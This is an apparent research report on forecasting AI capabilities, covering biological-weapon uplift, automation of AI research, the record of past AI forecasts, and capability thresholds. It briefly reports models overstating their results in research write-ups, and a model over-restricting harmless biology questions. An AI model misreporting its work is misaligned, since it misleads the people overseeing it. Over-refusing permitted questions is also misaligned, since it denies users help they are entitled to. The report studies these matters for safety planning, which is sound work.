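Until those results exist, forecasts should give separate dates for novices and for attackers who already have the practical skills. The central date for novices should be later than one based on written scores alone, with a wide range that starts close to the present. The 2025 trial gives no reason to assume that planning errors will protect against newer models. The date for skilled attackers should be earlier, since models may need only to improve their plans. That range should also be wide because nobody has measured the effect in a laboratory.

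### Acting before the evidence is clear

Developers can add safeguards before there is proof of uplift. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting can leave society exposed. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how easy it would be to correct.

In the FRI survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell by 0.85 percentage points, to 0.4%, if developers protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. If there were only a 10% chance that AI had given non-experts this ability, the expected reduction would be 0.085 points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that means 85 fewer expected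 deaths a year. The survey estimates are guesses, and developers can't impose DNA screening themselves, but the example shows why even a small chance that AI helps people make a virus can justify a safeguard.

Safeguards can also restrict harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model had been passing harmless questions about health and biology to a less capable model. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The original restrictions inconvenienced users, but Anthropic could relax them within months. If it had released the model without them and later found that it helped people make weapons, it could not have undone any harm already caused.

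The METR post adds that developers need to start early because safeguards can take months to build. Waiting a few months for trial results may be acceptable when a developer controls access to a model and can tighten its safeguards later. A developer that releases a model's weights (the files needed to run it) can't recall the copies, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release.

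## Automating AI research: checkable work and research judgement

Developers also set capability thresholds for AI research, even though a better training method harms nobody by itself. Their main concern is that if AI does most of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and help with weapons could arrive sooner than past trends suggest, leaving developers less time to build safeguards for each new model. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that people would find it harder to understand or control what happens next. Companies also have a strong incentive to remove people from the process, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage.

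A threshold can refer to acceleration, in which AI makes research much faster while people still direct it, or to full automation, in which the research no longer needs people. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current policy includes an acceleration threshold. A model meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation, and the forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind lists neither as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. A gap in AI's abilities delays full automation until AI can fill it, but acceleration can come sooner because people can fill the gap while they still direct the work.

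### Work that a computer can check

Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier AI company, grouped them into six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A forecaster can also sort such tasks by how much time and compute it takes to check the result automatically.

A speedup to training code is easy to check, because an agent can time the new version against the old one. The agent can try thousands of variants and keep the fastest, and developers can use the same measurement as a reward in reinforcement learning. There is no such score for choosing which question to study or judging whether a surprising result means anything. Researchers may find out whether they were right only after a long and expensive training run, or after customers have used the finished model for months.

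The researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this order, with engineering easier to automate than idea generation. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that some coding is difficult too, because some software, including systems that run on many machines at once, is hard to build through small, repeated improvements. AI systems can rely less on trial and error when a task depends more on clever ideas.

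### Tests of open-ended research

Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The gain was measurable, so the lack of a score can't fully explain the failure. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

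In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that is harder to score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tables can handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and open access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

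The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. During the runs, the researchers intervened only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The median prediction for the research itself was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

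The agents' choices about what to try were much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other used small experiments and artificial changes to the data to reject six approaches within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the research.

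A second run of the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, repeated most of these failures, though it improved on the first by finding a real dataset to work with. The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have influenced the design.

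Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and the same restriction may have lowered its score in Epoch's test. It's also unclear how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of this kind. A developer might make rapid progress just by improving scores on well-chosen metrics.

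### Faster progress with people still in charge

The most detailed outside evidence about a developer's own research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. They measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models.

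METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

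Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

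The acceleration is compatible with the two rejected papers. Anthropic's researchers still choose the questions and interpret the results, so AI can speed up the work without having good judgement. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Scores on those tasks could rise twice as fast while models' judgement barely improved.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. She uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important:

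speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If computing power stays the same, finding better methods twice as fast takes four times the labour. Overall progress also depends on training compute, which hasn't grown faster, so doubling its pace would require better methods to arrive two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Self-reports can be badly wrong, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour counted for a third of the result instead of half, the four-to-nine range would become eight to 27.

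Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Two points are too few to establish the shape of the trend. A straight line through them would reach 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve would reach it in early 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work resembles the work people have already handed over.

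For other hazards, the acceleration matters even if full automation is years away. If the length of tasks an AI can complete doubled every seven months, going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks would take about 37 months, or about 20 months at 1.9 times that pace. This adjustment applies only to trends fitted mainly to data from before October 2025, since trends fitted to later data already include some of the acceleration.

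### The case that judgement will follow soon

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

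In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Two of the three August authors had expected even the coding milestone to come after 2027.

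They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
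| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't include any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. In the last method's median run, AI's research judgement already matches that of a median researcher in September 2026. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because runs that fit both figures tend to have slower growth than runs that fit only the November figure.

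Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If either source is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The full model also has a poor record on this question. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

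The forecasts depend most on the assumption that research judgement keeps improving with general progress. Experiments on transfer between subjects give some reason to doubt this, since gains in checkable skills often carried over only partly.

### How one slow skill changes the date

In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) modifies the AI Futures model to see what happens if one part of research judgement lags. He separates two things a good researcher has to predict. One is how much of a small experiment's gain will survive at full scale. The other, which he calls validity, is how far a better test score will mean a more useful model in practice.

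A developer can check a prediction about scale by running the larger experiment and reading the score. Having this check also makes it easier to train AI to predict well. Checking whether the score is valid is harder and requires real-world use, because a model may have learned to do well on the test without becoming more useful.

The AI Futures model measures research judgement in standard deviations across human researchers. It assumes that AI's judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for judgement about scale but lowers it to 0.5 for judgement about validity. His model then predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. With both rates at 3, it predicts June 2027, so the lower rate for validity delays the forecast date by 20 months.

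The effect is so large because gaining 3 standard deviations takes one year of progress at the higher rate and six at the lower one. If research runs at twice the 2025 pace, this takes six months or three years of calendar time. In Bodkin's model the pace keeps rising, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Bodkin built this illustrative model with Claude Fable 5.2. He gives reasons to expect judgement about validity to lag, but the rate of 0.5 is his assumption and could be too high or too low. The model is most useful for showing which measurement would improve the forecast. For now, a range of dates for full automation should include both 2027 and 2029, with some probability on later years.

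### The case for a widening gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between performance on easily verified tasks and performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, forecasts based on checkable tasks will predict full automation too early, and the error will grow over time.

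Kapoor and Narayanan were both on the team behind the two rejected papers, their main evidence. The study shows a wide gap, but it covers only one short period, so it can't show that the gap is growing. It also contains a sign of improvement, since trial runs with the same model but without extended reasoning produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors.

Narayanan also makes an argument that would hold even if agents became more creative. He thinks people will hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and will keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. On Anthropic's scale of automation, no work was yet at level 5, which seems to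 mean full autonomy on a task.

METR's assessment is evidence against applying that comparison to AI research. People still direct the work at Anthropic, yet progress has roughly doubled, at least on tasks with clear answers. Narayanan's argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that people will soon become unnecessary.

Computing power could limit progress even if AI's judgement catches up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner than he did before. He thinks the assessment counts against the view that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. He writes that whether full automation would lead to ever faster progress "could still go either way".

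### Evidence that could settle the disagreement in 2027

Repeating the test on unpublished papers with current models and new questions would be most informative, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this regularly. If the AI Futures Project is right, agents' papers should improve quickly during 2027, and the original authors should be accepting many of them by the end of the year. If the gap is widening, agents will keep setting records on checkable tasks while their papers still get scores of 1 or 2.

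The repeat needs more than two papers. Agents with a true acceptance rate of 30%, the collaborators' median prediction, would have both papers rejected about half the time, but would have ten out of ten rejected only 3% of the time. Researchers who repeat Epoch's test of invention will also need a method that humans invented too recently for the models to have learned about it.

AI reviewers might provide an earlier sign. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use their verdicts as a reward in training, and judgement becomes much more like a checkable skill. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers could test AI reviewers fairly cheaply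 by giving them strong and weak unpublished papers that experts have already graded. If the reviewers can tell them apart, forecasters should expect full automation sooner, even if no agent has yet written a good paper.

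## How past forecasts erred and what margin of error follows

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI research will be automated, but the dates in many older AI forecasts have passed, and the errors in those forecasts can guide how wide today's ranges should be. Some forecasters gave dates that were too early because they saw a machine do one difficult thing well and concluded that it would soon do much more, while others gave dates that were too late after seeing a machine do badly at one thing or improve slowly.

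### One strong skill taken for broad competence

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects early AI forecasts that did not come true on time. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. A few years later, Marvin Minsky thought researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. By 1973, reviews for the British and American governments were so negative about the field that both countries cut its funding sharply.

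The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus blamed such forecasts on the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuous path, so any improvement in a program, however small, brings it closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The early programs worked, but forecasters could not infer from their success what obstacles lay further along. Similarly, a model's high scores on four stages of an attack are little evidence of whether it can complete the fifth.

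*Moravec's paradox* helps explain why the next step is so often harder than it looks. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving rely on parts of the brain that evolved over an immense period, while deliberate reasoning is a recent addition that depends on them. People see and move without noticing any effort, so they underestimate how much computation these skills need.

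The paradox is a reason not to judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how much effort it takes a human. It can't be used to predict how long any particular skill will stay out of reach, and forecasters who use it that way can be wrong in the other direction.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2016. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He said people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The country has a shortage of radiologists, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since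 said he was speaking only about image analysis.

Even that narrower claim was only partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such tools can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on images from other hospitals. They also cover a small part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so a perfect image reader would have left almost two-thirds of their work. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let software work without a doctor.

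The outcome was different where image reading makes up more of the work. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) studies iKang, a Chinese chain of health-screening centres that interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. iKang gave the first reading of images to AI and reduced its number of radiologists. Hinton's forecast might have been more accurate if it had been about screening centres.

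Forecasts about self-driving cars went wrong in a similar way. In 2015 a headline in *The Guardian* predicted that readers would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 an article in *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell notes that none of these predictions had come true by mid-2021.

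Driverless cars arrived later and on a much smaller scale. Waymo, the leading American service, opened to the public in three more cities in September 2026, for a total of 14, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, which Herger (2026) lists in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to roughly 3,600 cars, less than half a per cent of the million Musk forecast. Waymo's cars still completed about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

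Self-driving cars impressed people by handling ordinary driving, but rare situations have been harder to automate. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what they should do. So many requests arrived at once that some cars blocked junctions while they waited. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the episode in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the latest annual review of the dated forecasts he published in 2018. Many readers thought those forecasts were very pessimistic, but Brooks finds that overall they were slightly too optimistic.

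### One weak skill taken for a long delay

Critics of AI have made the opposite mistake. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocks Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms now play it. Dreyfus, who accused optimists of the first-step fallacy, had treated a weakness in the machines of his day as a lasting limit.

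Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests over the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the first results. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. Scores had been rising only slowly as models grew, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The result was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On the academic test MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests.

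The website that collected the forecasts limited how wide some ranges could be, but this explains only part of the error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt grades his own forecasts, for which he had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. The 2023 results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, close to the middle of his ranges. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The professional forecasters from the first contest again missed badly on MMLU. Forecasters could therefore use the first year's surprise to improve, but only by changing their method.

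The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested a larger group of 169 superforecasters and specialists. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. Four of these were about AI, three on written tests and one on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists gave it 24.6%.

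If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, they should be compared with 50% rather than 100%, because a well-calibrated group's results should fall in the upper half of its ranges as often as in the lower half. By that standard, specialists underestimated the speed of progress by a moderate amount and superforecasters by a large one. Four questions are too few for a precise correction, especially when all four depend on language models.

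People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake more recently. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours. The long-term trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast more because recent progress had been faster. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year, measured in doublings.

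That measurement was very uncertain, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would have meant almost no progress. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more convincing. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She revised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. By late 2026, the best models were finishing tasks that take people about a working week, already at the top of her original range.

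The largest miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had thought models might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack new insights, so he took one weak skill as a sign of a long delay.

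### How long named weaknesses last

Some weaknesses disappear soon after researchers build a test to measure them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that scores on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, then to 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 that December. On FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics released in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of release, and according to Todd it was 94% by September 2026.

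Steady progress can be hard to see when scores are low. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through scores near zero will therefore tend to underestimate future progress.

Manual dexterity has remained a weakness for much longer. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His forecast fits Moravec's paradox, but it has nine years to run, and the history of other named weaknesses is a reason not to rely on it completely. For many hazards, poor dexterity matters little because a person can do the manual work. It matters more for forecasts of laboratory work or sabotage carried out without human help.

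### Forecasters scored against 2025 and 2026

Todd compared forecasts from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. In Todd's judgement, someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

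In a formal forecast in August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. Most members of his forecasting panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. Progress followed the faster trend that began in 2024, and he attributes his early errors mainly to placing his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

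The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the estimate to about 75% in July. A year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

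The individual results behind this average varied widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI's contribution to AI research was also behind schedule, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. For time horizons, the result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed, and that graph contained an error.

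Todd points out that the scenario in *AI 2027* was the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that it came earlier than their median date. Applying the 75% figure to someone else's median date would therefore be a mistake.

### Memorable failures are not a fair sample

Mitchell collected real examples of forecasts to illustrate overconfidence, and Todd collected real examples to argue that people had underestimated AI. Neither set shows how often forecasts fail, because people rarely quote a dull forecast that came true ten years later. People also tend to ask for forecasts about new tests on which models score close to zero, where a large surprise can only be upward. Some forecasters, including Todd, Brooks, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded their own forecasts and had to decide what counted as a success.

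A tournament avoids part of this problem, because its organisers fix the questions in advance and score every one that comes due. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Corrections to AI forecasts therefore can't be based on a general rule that experts underestimate technology.

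Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suit these formulas. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend. Anyone who adjusts a trend by judgement should therefore keep the unadjusted forecast too, and check later which was closer.

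Even a large miss on one question at one date is weak evidence of bias, because the direction of the miss can depend on luck. The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and a score of 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts came due. The record until then had been about 7%, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high and the same forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

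Forecasting errors that share a cause should count roughly as one error. The surprises on FrontierMath, the Olympiad and open mathematical problems all reflect rapid progress in mathematical reasoning. They are strong evidence that forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were too slow, but they are not three independent reasons to predict an earlier date for AI capabilities in laboratory work.

### Working out a margin of error

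The most useful records are of forecasts about the same field, made over a similar period. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can build up a record on events that happen once. The forecaster writes down a range for each question, waits, and compares the forecast progress with the actual progress:

r = actual progress / forecast progress

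If r is 2, progress was twice as fast as expected. For test scores, it's better to measure progress in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), than in percentage points, which understate gains near 0% or 100%.

A survey from the start of 2025 provides a small record of this kind. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The first four columns below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and r is calculated from them. RE-Bench scores aren't percentages, so its r compares raw gains.

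| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

The forecasters did well on average but underestimated progress on cybersecurity by nearly a factor of two. Some had assumed developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The values of r are approximate, partly because o3's results came out around the time of the survey. Using o3's 71.7% as the starting score for SWE-bench lowers its r to about 0.5.

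The typical error, measured as the root mean square of ln r, is 0.37 for these five tests. This means the real pace typically differed from the forecast by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

Suppose a trend predicts that models will reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months, with an 80% range of 19 to 30 months. That range reflects only the scatter of the scores around the trend line, and each end is a factor of 1.25 from the centre. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so the two sources of error combine like this:

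√[(ln 1.25)² + (1.28 × 0.37)²] = 0.52

Since e^0.52 is about 1.7, the new range runs from 24 / 1.7 to 24 × 1.7, or about 14 to 40 months. The central date is unchanged, but the range is now 26 months wide instead of 11. The calculation assumes that an error in the pace persists for two years, although the survey covered only one. If fast and slow years tended to cancel out, the range could be narrower.

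The range depends heavily on which past forecasts are included. The two well-known misses from 2022 have r values of about 3.9 for MATH and 1.9 for MMLU, and adding only those two would widen the range to about 10 to 56 months. That choice would be biased, because the contest had two other tests with smaller errors. On one of them, which measures whether models can resist deliberately altered images, progress was slower than forecast.

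A forecaster should move the central estimate only when forecasts in the same field keep missing in the same direction. Cybersecurity is a reasonable candidate, because Cybench scores rose faster than forecast in 2025 and new models then exceeded AISI's revised trend in 2026. One value of r is too little evidence for a full correction, so a forecaster might move halfway on the logarithmic scale, to a pace 1.4 times the original. The central estimate then falls from 24 months to 17, with a range of about 10 to 29 months. If the original 24 months already came from the faster recent trend, this adjustment would count the same faster progress twice.

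### Errors from the measurements themselves

A forecast can also miss because the test changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original task set and the larger one that replaced it. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Models that exactly met a forecast of three doublings on the old scale would therefore appear to have gained about 3.6 on the new one. Forecasters should name the version of the test and, if the test changes, convert the result before scoring the forecast, including the uncertainty in the conversion.

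Costa's audit of public evidence about AI progress also found that 73% of its quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Measurements from one programme can share an error, for instance if its tasks suit models unusually well. More measurements from that programme make the trend line look more certain without removing the error. The margin of error should shrink only when a different group, using different tasks, finds a similar pace.

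### Separate corrections for tests and for the world

Brooks distinguishes the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy, and thinks many people wrongly treat them as the same. The results of the 2025 survey support this distinction. Forecasters who predicted benchmark results fairly well expected three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Some real-world forecasts were too low and others too high, so no single adjustment to benchmark forecasts would have corrected them.

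Biology is a good example of the two errors in one field, since specialists dated success on a written virology test years too late and greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete laboratory tasks. A forecaster who kept one record for biology might average these errors and conclude that no correction was necessary. It's better to split the date:

date of harm = date of the test result + delay before the ability works in practice

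Forecasters can correct the predicted test date using the record of past benchmark forecasts, and the delay between passing the test and real-world use using the record of laboratory trials, incidents and deployments. For AI in 2025 and 2026, the first correction would usually have moved the test date earlier. The delay needs its own wide range because it was long for driverless cars but could be close to zero for a hacking skill that works on real systems straight away.

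Radiology and self-driving are poor guides to how long that delay will be for misuse, and forecasters who applied their delays to cyberattacks would predict dates that are too late. Criminals don't need the regulatory approval and insurance cover that American hospitals do. A hacker can also fail nine times in ten and still do harm, while a driverless taxi has to be safe on almost every trip. The drop in software's accuracy on unfamiliar hospital images is more relevant, because an attacker also faces systems that differ from those in the test.

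## Setting thresholds and testing intervals

A forecast is useful only if it leads someone to act in time. Because safeguards take time to build and tests happen only at intervals, a developer or regulator needs an *alert threshold* as well as a capability threshold. The alert threshold is a lower test result at which work on the safeguards starts. The right gap between the two thresholds depends on how fast the capability is growing, so a forecaster who misjudges the pace will leave too little time to build the safeguards or cause them to be added too soon.

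### What the current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon, where the specialist is one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. The other two thresholds cover models that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings and models that automate research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

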